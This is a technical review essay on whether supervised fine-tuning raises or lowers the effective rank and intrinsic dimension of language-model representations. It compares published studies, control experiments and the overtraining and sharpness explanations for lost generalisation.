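Yang and Park trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

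In one version, the researchers added each city's true coordinates to the model's representations through a learned linear map, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. In another version, they shuffled the coordinates so each city consistently received a wrong location. The model still learned the fine-tuning task for cities within a group, but its accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 0.17.

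Both versions supply the same set of points, so no measure of dimension could distinguish the true coordinates from the shuffled ones, but the model generalised only with the true ones. The experiment is a clear example of how two sets of points with the same shape can differ greatly in usefulness. The effective rank of the model's full representations may still have differed between the two versions, because those representations contain more than these coordinates.

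Yang and Park also give a reason not to rely too heavily on in-distribution performance, which worked well for Kulkarni and colleagues. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds and had pretraining losses within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, median accuracy on held-out questions within a group was 0.89, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models that failed on the mixed questions often did as well on familiar questions as models that succeeded. The OLMo result may therefore hold for general text prediction but not for every kind of fine-tuning.

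### Weight updates measured against noise

Altaf asks what a rank means without something to compare it with. The subject here is the weight update, and the main comparison is with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise. For an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, five common measures gave these results, each as a percentage of the maximum rank:

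| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Shortfall from noise, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 50% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The measures disagree because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The energy of a direction is its squared singular value, and the stable rank is 1 divided by the strongest direction's share of the total energy. Suppose a matrix has 100 directions, one with 20% of the energy and 99 that divide the rest equally. A simple count gives 100 and the effective rank from singular values is about 96, but the participation ratio is 21.5 and the stable rank is 5. A researcher could correctly describe this matrix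 as either almost full rank or highly concentrated.

Altaf then tested whether instruction data affected the stable rank of the update by training the model on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, or Wikipedia text with the words of each article shuffled. The optimiser settings were the same and the number of tokens was nearly the same. The stable ranks were 9.7%, 9.3%, 9.4% and 4.2%, respectively. Instructions therefore gave a similar result to ordinary text and code, while the shuffled text, which contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update. Altaf has no explanation for this. In a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the type of data made more difference, but the figure for instructions still fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

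DPO gave a similar result. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is no better than chance. Their updates had almost the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5%). Stable rank therefore gave almost no indication of whether a model had learned the preferences, though this test used only one starting model and fairly weak preference training.

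The difference between two unrelated models can have about the same stable rank as a fine-tuning update. Altaf found that the main published version of OLMo 2 1B was not the model from which AI2 had made the SFT version. The two models did not share an initialisation, but the stable rank of the difference between them was 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for the real update. Rounding can also distort the measurement. Altaf's first runs stored the weights at low precision, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, so much of the measured "update" was an artefact.

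### A damaged model with almost the same rank

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found that the effective rank of the full weight matrices hardly changes between a base model and its released instruction-following version, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf confirmed the measurement for Qwen3-0.6B, where the real update changed the rank by only 0.13%.

Altaf then added a random update of the same size to each attention and feed-forward matrix of the base model. The effective rank changed by about 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Some of the damaged model's answers ran past the length limit, but only 7 or 8% of those it finished were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged model. The model with the real update scored 64.5% when tested in its own chat format. An almost unchanged rank can therefore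 accompany either a working assistant or a badly damaged model. One clear counterexample is enough to undermine the inference, although Altaf tested only one model on one task.

The same experiment shows that loss can be a misleading measure of generalisation. The random update raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 33.1. The real update raised it more, to 50.1, because a model trained to act as an assistant is worse at predicting encyclopedia articles. Loss on this unfamiliar text therefore makes real post-training look more harmful than the random update, even though only the random update destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems.

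### Control runs for claims about SFT

Altaf measured weights, and a small change in their rank does not imply a small change in the rank of representations. But similar controls would make the rise that Li and colleagues found during Tülu's SFT much easier to interpret.

The simplest of these is a random update. A researcher would add noise to each of the base model's weight matrices, equal in size to the SFT update to that matrix, and measure the effective rank on the same FineWeb texts. If the rank rose by a similar amount, disturbing the weights could be enough to explain the expansion, without memorised instructions. If it stayed the same or fell, the explanation would have to involve what the model learned.

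Even then, any further training might have had the same effect. To check this, the researcher would continue training the base model on web text or code that contains no instructions, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size as in SFT. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the final learning rate affects the rank of representations, so the schedule needs to match. Because examples differ in length, one run cannot match both the number of tokens and the number of updates. Altaf therefore ran the code control twice, matching tokens the first time and updates the second.

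A control that reuses the SFT prompts and answers but pairs each prompt with an answer to a different one would test the memorisation claim more directly. The model could still learn the general style of the answers, but it could fit the pairings only by memorising them. If memorising individual examples drives the expansion, the rank should rise at least as much as in ordinary SFT, provided the model trains long enough to fit the mismatched pairs. Repeating each run with a second seed would show how large a difference must be to stand out from the variation between seeds.

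### Following one model through training

A measure that fails to order differently trained models correctly may still be useful for tracking a single model during training. This is probably the best defence of the work by Li and colleagues, because Tülu's rank rose within one SFT run. Their test on two chat datasets is also better matched than the OLMo comparison, since all its base models came from one pretraining run and went through the same fine-tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues themselves recommend comparing rank only between models with matched training settings, and in Pythia-14M a sudden drop in rank coincided with a real problem. The defence is weaker for comparisons between Tülu's SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, because developers usually change the learning rate and other settings between stages.

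Work on image networks gives this defence some support. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 networks and found that performance generally rose with rank among networks trained by the same method, even when learning rate and weight decay varied. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On photographs of cars, for example, the best network trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank.

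Choosing the best checkpoint from a single run is harder. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for an image classifier without labels from the new data. Selecting by torsion, a geometric measure, gave the checkpoint from epoch 199, which was also the best on unfamiliar images, with an accuracy of 0.90. Selecting by curvature, another geometric measure, gave the checkpoint from epoch 60, with an accuracy of 0.71. Neither measure is effective rank, and the best checkpoint came so late in training that taking the last one would probably have worked about as well.

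*LiDAR* (2023) found that effective rank tracked performance poorly within a single training run of I-JEPA, a method that trains an image network to predict hidden parts of a picture from the rest. The rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and the network's performance on other tasks peaked far from the point where the rank was highest. The paper's alternative measure applies the effective rank formula after discounting variation that does not help with the training task. This measure rose steadily and tracked performance much more closely.

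Tracking the number of dimensions within a single run avoids the confusion caused by different training settings, but a developer would still need to know whether a rise is good or bad for that kind of model and data. The only way to find out is to test earlier runs of the same kind on unfamiliar inputs.

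## Do the measurements really conflict?

Li and colleagues found that SFT raises the dimension of a model's representations, while Ruppik and colleagues, in *Less is More*, found that fine-tuning mostly lowers it. Both could be right, because the teams measured different quantities, on different texts, in different models. No study has measured one SFT run in all these ways, so anyone explaining the disagreement has to compare papers that differ in several respects at once.

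### A curve with one dimension and ten directions

A simple example of how far effective rank and intrinsic dimension can diverge is the curve that the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

traces as t goes through a full turn. When k is 1, this is an ordinary circle. Larger values of k add faster oscillations in new directions.

If t is spread evenly over the turn, every coordinate has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix therefore has 2k equal eigenvalues, and the effective rank is 2k. The intrinsic dimension is 1 for any k, because t alone determines a point on the curve. Going from k = 1 to k = 5 raises the effective rank from 2 to 10 and leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. Replacing the k = 5 curve with a flat, filled-in disc lowers the effective rank from 10 to 2 but raises the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 2.

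The extra directions are useful even though they add no new variable. Suppose t is the time of day, and a linear classifier must label each moment as busy or quiet on a road. On the circle, it can separate only one busy period from one quiet period, but on the k = 5 curve it can separate up to five of each. SFT could likewise raise a model's effective rank without raising its intrinsic dimension, by adding finer distinctions along variables the model already represents.

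In practice the two measures may be less independent than this, because an estimator needs enough points to detect the curve. Eleven evenly spaced points on the k = 5 curve are all the same distance from one another. Every point's second neighbour is therefore as far away as its first, so TwoNN's estimate of the dimension would be infinite. With sparse data, a more tightly wound curve can appear to have a higher dimension.

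### The studies side by side

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on MMLU exam questions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations at every layer. They used Gride, which generalises TwoNN to more distant neighbours. They chose the 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours, so their estimates describe the representations at a coarser scale than TwoNN would.

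| Study | Measure, layer and tokens | Measurement texts | Fine-tuning data | Training | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank; final layer, last token | General web text | Tülu's broad instruction mixture | AI2's published recipe | Rise throughout |
| *Less is More*, RoBERTa | Local intrinsic dimension; final layer, sampled tokens | Dialogues, Wikipedia, Reddit | Dialogues | 5 epochs | Large fall on dialogues, little change elsewhere |
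| *Less is More*, GPT-2 | Same | Same | Wikipedia | 1,200 batches | Fall on Wikipedia, rise elsewhere |
| *Less is More*, dialogue tracker | Same | Dialogues | Labelled dialogues | 20 epochs | Fall, then level |
| *Less is More*, emotion classifier | Same | User messages | Messages with emotion labels | 8 epochs | Fall, then a smaller rise |
| Janapati and Ji | Intrinsic dimension; all layers, last token | Prompts from the task | One narrow task per model | LoRA, 15 epochs | Sometimes an early fall, then generally a rise |
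| Doimo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Intrinsic dimension; all layers, last token | MMLU questions | MMLU questions | LoRA, 6 epochs | Rise in the middle layers, apparently a fall in late ones |
| Yin and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension from 500 neighbours | Two question-answering sets | 756 varied tasks | 3,000 steps | Overall rise |
| Liu and colleagues | Effective rank; all tokens | 12,000 texts from six domains | General instructions, then mathematics, code and safety | Mostly LoRA, four stages | Fall at every stage |

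The table lists LoRA only where its use is clear. It also relies on the assumption that Li and colleagues used FineWeb for their Tülu measurements, since they specify it for their pretraining measurements and name no other texts for Tülu.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Effective rank rose in Tülu and fell in the models that Liu and colleagues trained, while intrinsic dimension rose in Yin and colleagues' study and fell in most of the *Less is More* experiments. Whether a study used LoRA doesn't fully explain it either, since studies that used it found changes in both directions.

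The choice of measurement texts is a better candidate for explaining the disagreement. When Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the dimension fell on familiar text and rose on unfamiliar text at the same checkpoint, so the direction of change can depend on the texts alone. Tülu's rise on web text fits this pattern if web text counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on instructions. However, a rise on unfamiliar text was not typical of Ruppik and colleagues' results. The dimension on such text hardly changed in their RoBERTa runs or when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on dialogues. Janapati and Ji also saw the dimension rise on prompts from the same task they were training on.

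Texts also differ in what the last token's vector is used to predict. After an MMLU question, it is one of four letters, while after a passage of web text, it could be any token in the vocabulary. Doimo and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, more than 70% of the MMLU questions fell into four or five large clusters, within which more than 90% of the points shared the same answer letter. A narrow task with a few fixed answers can therefore pull final-layer vectors together in a way that web text does not. This would help explain why the final-layer dimension falls on one kind of text and rises on another, though nobody has tested it by measuring Tülu on both.

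The results also depend on which layer is measured. In the same Llama-3-8B model, fine-tuning raised the estimated dimension near layer 16 from 14 to 21, but seems to have lowered it in the late layers. Doimo and colleagues report that models whose late-layer clusters match the answer letters best have a lower dimension there, and the fine-tuned models matched them best. They suggest that a model needs fewer features once it is encoding which letter to give. A single number for the whole model could hide both changes. The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the differing results, though, because Ruppik and colleagues saw the dimension fall in every layer on RoBERTa's fine-tuning data.

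Differences in the breadth of the fine-tuning data could explain several of the results. Complexity rose overall with Tülu's mixture and with Yin and colleagues' 756 tasks, while the clearest falls came from data with a single source. A model that has to distinguish many tasks may merge its representations less. The exception is the first stage of Liu and colleagues' sequence, in which general instruction tuning slightly lowered the effective rank.

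Breadth is also hard to separate from model size. The studies that found a rise above the base model's level mostly used models with at least 7 billion parameters, while most of the falls occurred in models with 1.5 billion or fewer. Size therefore separates the rises from the falls in the table about as well as breadth does. Li and colleagues found the same pretraining phases in small and large models, which is some evidence that size doesn't reverse the direction of change, but they tracked effective rank during SFT only at 8 billion parameters.

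Training time may explain why narrow tasks give mixed results, since complexity fell and then rose in the emotion classifier and some of the Llama models. This explanation fits Tülu less well, because Tülu's effective rank rose throughout SFT, so any initial fall would have had to end before the first saved checkpoint.

The results of Li and colleagues conflict most directly with those of Liu and colleagues, since both used the same kind of effective rank on a fixed set of texts. But Li and colleagues took only the last token's vector from each text, while Liu and colleagues pooled the vectors of all tokens, so their measure also includes variation within each text. If fine-tuning made the tokens within an answer more alike but the last tokens of different texts more distinct, the pooled rank could fall while the last-token rank rose. Liu and colleagues document their experiment poorly, though,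 so the conflict may not need this explanation.

### Prompting with examples against fine-tuning

Two of the studies also disagree about whether fine-tuning gives a higher dimension than prompting with examples. Prompting with examples means putting solved problems before the question, without changing the model's weights. In Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues estimated a peak dimension of 14 with no examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji, however, found a higher dimension with at least five examples than after fine-tuning, across all their models and datasets. They note the contradiction but do not resolve it.

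Their habit of averaging over layers is not the reason, because they report that prompting gave the higher dimension in every layer. The amount of training is a more likely cause. Both teams used LoRA with a rank of 64 and updated the weights on 16 examples at a time, but the runs differed in other ways:

| | Doimo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Janapati and Ji, comparison with prompting |
|---|---|---|
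| Training examples | 1,439 | 1,000 |
| Epochs | 6 | 4 |
| Weight updates, roughly | 540 | 250 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Doimo and colleagues therefore made about twice as many updates at twice the learning rate. Their model answered 94.8% of its training questions correctly but only about 65% of the test questions, so it had learned much that was specific to the training set. In their longer runs, Janapati and Ji found that the dimension of the same model's representations on MMLU kept rising throughout fine-tuning. If Janapati and Ji had trained longer before comparing fine-tuning with prompting, the gap might have narrowed or reversed.

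The prompts differed as well. Doimo and colleagues took their examples from a set with only five per subject, so two five-example prompts on the same subject would contain the same examples, though perhaps in a different order. Janapati and Ji drew theirs at random from 1,000 training examples, so their prompts also varied in ways unrelated to the question, which could raise the dimension. They checked whether reusing examples across prompts explained why the dimension levels off as prompts get longer, and found that it probably did not. That check does not cover the comparison with fine-tuning, so this explanation is untested, as is the one based on training time.

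Doimo and colleagues chose the amount of fine-tuning data so that the model's accuracy would match its accuracy with five-example prompting. The two accuracies were close, at 64.8% and 65.1%, but the peak dimensions were 21 and 16.5. Two methods can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy with quite different dimensions, so it is risky to treat either dimension as the right one for the task.

### Changes that these measures miss

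Fine-tuning can also reorganise representations without changing their effective rank. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) used synonyms and dictionary definitions to train a model that turns a sentence or phrase into a single vector. They used contrastive training rather than SFT, pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing others apart.

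The effective rank barely changed, from 247.0 to 247.2. But the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors fell from 0.126 to 0.012, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The model also got better at its task, ranking the right definition in its top ten for 65% of terms, up from 55%.

These results are compatible because the average cosine similarity depends on any component that all the vectors share. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine similarity equals the squared length of their average, so the length of the average vector fell from about 0.35 to 0.11. Li and colleagues subtract the average before computing effective rank. This removes the shared component, so a change in its size need not affect the effective rank.

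This is another reason to doubt that a near-diagonal kernel can be inferred from Tülu's expansion. Shrinking the shared component could bring the kernel closer to diagonal without any expansion.

In the encoder study, whether the effective rank stays the same also depends on how the researchers form the vector. The figures above come from averaging the tokens of the final layer. When Mohr and colleagues combined the last four layers instead, the effective rank was 177.0 for the untrained model, 193.9 after training, and 239.4 when training included deliberately misleading definitions. By that measure, fine-tuning expands the representations. Mohr and colleagues argue that contrastive training reorganises the space because the vectors have a fixed number of coordinates, but that number only sets an upper limit on effective rank. Each condition used only one random seed.

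Other studies use similar terms but measure different things. *GRRR* (2026) found that both SFT and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of a model's weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. This is compatible with a change in representations, because Kulkarni and colleagues found little relationship between the rank of one important weight matrix and that of the final-layer vectors. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that SFT moves some structures in a model's representations further from the base model than reinforcement learning does. This result concerns distance, and a set of representations can move far without changing shape.

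*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) is about the variety of a model's reasoning paths, not the complexity of its representations, so it doesn't confirm the Tülu result, despite its title. A model could write many different solutions to each problem while representing all the problems in a few directions, or represent every problem distinctly and always solve each one in the same way. The finding is closer to what Li and colleagues measured with repeated attempts at mathematics problems than to effective rank.

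### When SFT raises complexity

The effect of SFT on the complexity of representations varies. The most consistent finding is that the final layer's local intrinsic dimension falls when a fairly small model is trained and measured on the same kind of text. This held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, on both training and held-out text. In models that learned labelled answers, the dimension fell at least early in training.

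The evidence for a rise comes from quite different conditions. Training on a broad instruction mixture raised final-layer effective rank on general web text, but this evidence comes from only one model, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Intrinsic dimension generally rises in Llama models trained for many passes over a small dataset, even on prompts from the task itself. In the middle layers, it can be well above the base model's level by the time the model has nearly memorised its training questions.

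SFT may narrow the representations of inputs that resemble its training data and spread out the representations of other inputs. This explanation would reconcile the most results. GPT-2 showed this pattern after training on Wikipedia, but no one has tested for it in a model trained on a broad instruction mixture. If the explanation is right, Tülu's effective rank should rise less on its own instruction prompts than on web text, or fall. If it rose equally on both, the breadth of the data or the size of the model would be a more likely explanation.

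## Do added dimensions cause the loss of generalisation?

Li and colleagues link the dimensions that SFT adds to weaker performance on unfamiliar inputs, but their test on two chat datasets varied how long the base model had trained before SFT, not the added dimensions themselves. Two other explanations fit the results at least as well. Long pretraining may make a model easier to damage, or SFT may do harm by rotating the directions a model already uses.

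### What the test on two chat datasets varied

Effective rank rose across the OLMo-2-1B checkpoints, but these were base models that had not yet undergone SFT. The rise during SFT was in Tülu, which has about eight times as many parameters.

| | Tülu 3.1 | OLMo-2-1B series |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Progress through SFT | Length of pretraining before SFT |
| Effective rank | Rose during SFT | Rose in the base models |
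| Loss on unfamiliar data | Not reported | Levelled off or got slightly worse |

Neither column covers both the added dimensions and the loss of generalisation. To connect them, one would need to know how much SFT raised the rank of each OLMo checkpoint, and whether the checkpoints with the largest increases did worst on unfamiliar data.

The word "degrading" is also a problem, because it implies that a model was better on the unfamiliar data before SFT, but the losses that Li and colleagues describe were measured after it. A base model has had little training on conversation, so training on one set of conversations could easily help it predict another. Suppose that longer pretraining lowers a base model's loss on AlpacaFarm from 2.2 to 2.0, while the loss after SFT stays at 1.8. SFT would then help both models, but it would help the one with longer pretraining less. This is compatible with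 the flat line after SFT that the captions describe, and with the slight rise that the text mentions.

The win rates compare a model tuned on Anthropic-HH with one tuned on AlpacaFarm, using prompts that suit the second, so a change in the win rate could come from either model. A standard way to model such contests gives each model a strength and sets the log-odds of winning equal to the difference in strengths. The observed fall from 14% to 9% then means the gap widened by about 0.5. Longer pretraining would produce this fall if it raised the strength of the Anthropic-HH model by 0.5 and that of the AlpacaFarm model by 1.0, even though the late Anthropic-HH model would then beat its early counterpart about 62% of the time.

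The Anthropic-HH model also received more training. Its dataset has about 161,000 examples, while AlpacaFarm has about 17,700, so with the same batch size and two passes through each, the Anthropic-HH model gets roughly nine times as many weight updates. Part of the gap could therefore come from the amount of fine-tuning rather than its content. If late checkpoints are more easily damaged by changes to their weights, the extra updates would hurt them most.

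### Overtraining

Li and colleagues call their late checkpoints "overtrained", a term from earlier work that offers a different explanation. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, the predecessor of the model that Li and colleagues used. The base model kept improving throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After SFT on Anthropic-HH, however, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. This was the level of a model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint separately, so a poor learning rate for the late checkpoints probably didn't cause the drop.

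OLMo-7B showed no such drop, at least up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear whether overtraining affects Tülu. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Tülu's base model, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The drop in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but nobody knows whether that ratio is the right way to compare models of different sizes.

To find out why late checkpoints do worse, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. Noise of a given size raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. As pretraining increased, the perplexity of the noisy models fell at first, then rose once this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. With larger noise, the rise began after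 less pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern on several datasets, including mathematics and code.

Random noise contains no instructions to memorise. The noise result therefore shows that a model can become worse at predicting ordinary text after its weights change, even if it has stored no training examples in new or old dimensions. Noise and SFT may still do damage in different ways.

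Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple linear network, the product of two d-by-d matrices. During pretraining it learns the singular values of a target matrix one at a time, from largest to smallest. They call each singular value a feature. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But with noise of variance γ² on every weight, each learned feature also adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, because the noise in each matrix is multiplied by the learned weights in the other. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, learning a feature lowers the noisy loss only if its strength exceeds 2. A feature of strength 5 lowers it by 15, and one of strength 1 raises it by 1.

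They assume that the fine-tuning task uses the same directions as the pretraining task, but with different strengths. Suppose the strengths are 5, 3 and 1 in pretraining and 5, 4 and 3 in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves each feature learned in pretraining to its new strength, but leaves any unlearned feature at zero.

| Features learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning |
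|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |

The base model improves all the way down the table, but the fine-tuned model is best with two features. Fine-tuning never adds a direction, so added directions cannot cause the forgetting in this model. Springer and colleagues do not calculate effective rank, but it is easy to do. When all three features are learned and the two matrices are balanced, the variance of the hidden representation along each feature's direction equals the strength of that feature. Fine-tuning makes the variance more even, which raises the effective rank from about 2.55 to 2.94. A researcher who measured only effective rank and loss would see expansion and forgetting together, and might wrongly conclude that the network had stored something in new dimensions.

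Dimension still matters in this theory, because each feature that pretraining adds is another direction that fine-tuning can damage. That would fit the OLMo-2-1B series, in which the base model's rank rose with pretraining. But these directions hold useful knowledge from pretraining, whereas Li and colleagues are concerned with directions that hold quirks of the SFT data.

### Learning-rate decay and curvature

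Later researchers agree that late checkpoints are fragile but dispute whether the number of tokens is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so late checkpoints differ from early ones in learning rate as well as data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the decay in learning rate is largely responsible for the fragility.

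Their argument depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss as the weights change. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, beyond which the steps become unstable. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the same rule may not apply to them.

Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, let us separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of training tokens fairly cleanly, because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the decay began. In SmolLM3, the amount forgotten in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of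 training tokens alone were the cause, forgetting should have increased gradually throughout pretraining.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They estimate sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions change. Springer and colleagues measured something similar, so the new finding is mainly about when the fragility appears. It also does not fully replace the earlier account. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for every token budget in their small models to remove this difference, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. The two results may be compatible because a longer run spends more steps at a low learning rate.

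The OLMo-2-1B series has the same complication. Its learning rate fell steadily after the warmup, so the late checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate and a higher effective rank. Any of these could have caused their sensitivity to the SFT data.

Changing the curvature deliberately gives stronger evidence. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much a small weight update raises the pretraining loss:

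rise in loss ≈ ½ × (length of the update)² × (curvature along the update)

The damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the update's length. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to lower the curvature. At each step, SAM nudges the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

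In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and about 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It also held between models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not just a result of SAM producing less advanced models. Shortening the learning-rate decay also helped, as Rofin and colleagues would expect. The team then applied SAM during the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B, the model Li and colleagues used. The model forgot 31% less after SFT on mathematics problems, and 40% less when they stored its weights at 4-bit precision.

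This experiment examined how easily fine-tuning damages a base model, and the damage fell as expected. It isn't an independent replication of the original finding, because Springer was the first author of the earlier paper and helped supervise this one. It also doesn't show whether SAM changed the dimension of the representations.

Two other studies repeated parts of the original experiment. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can also make OLMo's fine-tuning on school mathematics problems less stable, so that a small disturbance changes the final model more. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH and an early version of the Tülu data. It either moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss or mixed in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout, instead of switching abruptly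 to instructions. Both methods kept most of the performance on the new task and reduced the harm from overtraining. They started from the same base checkpoints as ordinary SFT, with the same effective ranks, so a high rank in the base model cannot be enough on its own to cause the loss of generalisation.

### Turning directions instead of adding them

Overtraining concerns how fragile the base model is, which is separate from how SFT changes the representations when it causes harm. SFT could add directions, or rotate the existing ones so that they no longer match the directions later layers use. A pure rotation leaves effective rank unchanged, so it could not have produced the rise in Tülu's effective rank. But a rotation might still cause the harm, with the rise in rank as a side effect of SFT.

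Rofin and colleagues measured this kind of turning. They gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same texts, found the leading principal directions of each model's representations, and calculated the average angle between the two sets. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates, and scored them on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, a higher learning rate went with a larger angle and a lower score. Two models could therefore fit the fine-tuning data equally well but differ in how much general ability they had lost.

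Their explanation is that a model taking larger steps rotates further by the time it reaches a given loss, because doubling the step size roughly doubles the rotation but lowers the loss by less than twice as much. A late, sharp checkpoint behaves much like an early one with a higher learning rate. In SmolLM3, the angle after a fixed amount of fine-tuning stayed constant across pretraining checkpoints until the learning rate began to fall, then surged along with forgetting.

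However, the average angle doesn't completely separate turning existing directions from adding new ones. Suppose SFT adds one strong new direction that pushes an old one out of the top ten. Nine of the ten angles are then 0° and one is 90°, for an average of 9°. Turning all ten directions by 9° gives the same average. Rofin and colleagues show that the leading directions change more when a model forgets more, but that change could include some of the expansion that Li and colleagues describe.

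### Changes in the weights after SFT and reinforcement learning

Several groups have looked for the same distinction in the weights. Each weight matrix has a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions, and a singular value for each pair, which is the factor by which the matrix scales an input along that direction. Training can change the singular values, rotate the directions, or both. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) compared these changes after SFT and after RLVR. They measured rotation as the angles between the leading directions before and after training, and spectral drift as the size of the change in the list of singular values, divided by the size of the original list.

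Both were substantially larger after SFT. This held for a Qwen3-8B model that went through SFT and then RLVR, and for two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, one tuned with each method. In the 14B pair, 68% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 19% after SFT. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes the weights less because it works from the model's own answers, which keeps each step close to the current model.

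*GRRR*, which covers 12 sequences of SFT and reinforcement learning, appears to contradict this, since it found that both methods left the singular values almost unchanged. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the different measures used. *GRRR* compared the lists of singular values by cosine similarity, which was always above 0.9999. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so if every singular value grew by 2%, the drift by the other measure would be 0.02 but the cosine would be exactly 1. Even without uniform scaling, a cosine of 0.9999 allows a drift of about 0.014. SFT could easily cause many times as much drift as RLVR while both kept the cosine above 0.9999.

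Researchers still disagree about whether the drift matters and whether it distinguishes the methods. To test whether it matters, *GRRR* wrote each weight update in the base matrix's own directions and split it into three parts. One changes the strength of existing pairs of input and output directions, one mixes existing input directions with different output directions, and the third uses directions outside the set. The split is useful because updates of the same size can change the strengths, or singular values, by very different amounts. For example, if a matrix transmits one direction with strength 3 and another with strength 1, adding 0.3 to the first strength changes it to 3.3 and turns neither direction. Adding 0.3 as a link between the two pairs changes the strengths by less than 0.02 but turns the input directions by about 6°.

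The team then rebuilt each fine-tuned model without the part that changes strengths. Training had raised the average score on five mathematics tests by at least a point in 25 cases, and in 24 of them the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception was a small model trained by SFT on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and tended to keep reconsidering without reaching an answer. So the gains usually come from turning and rerouting, but strong SFT can also depend on the change in strengths.

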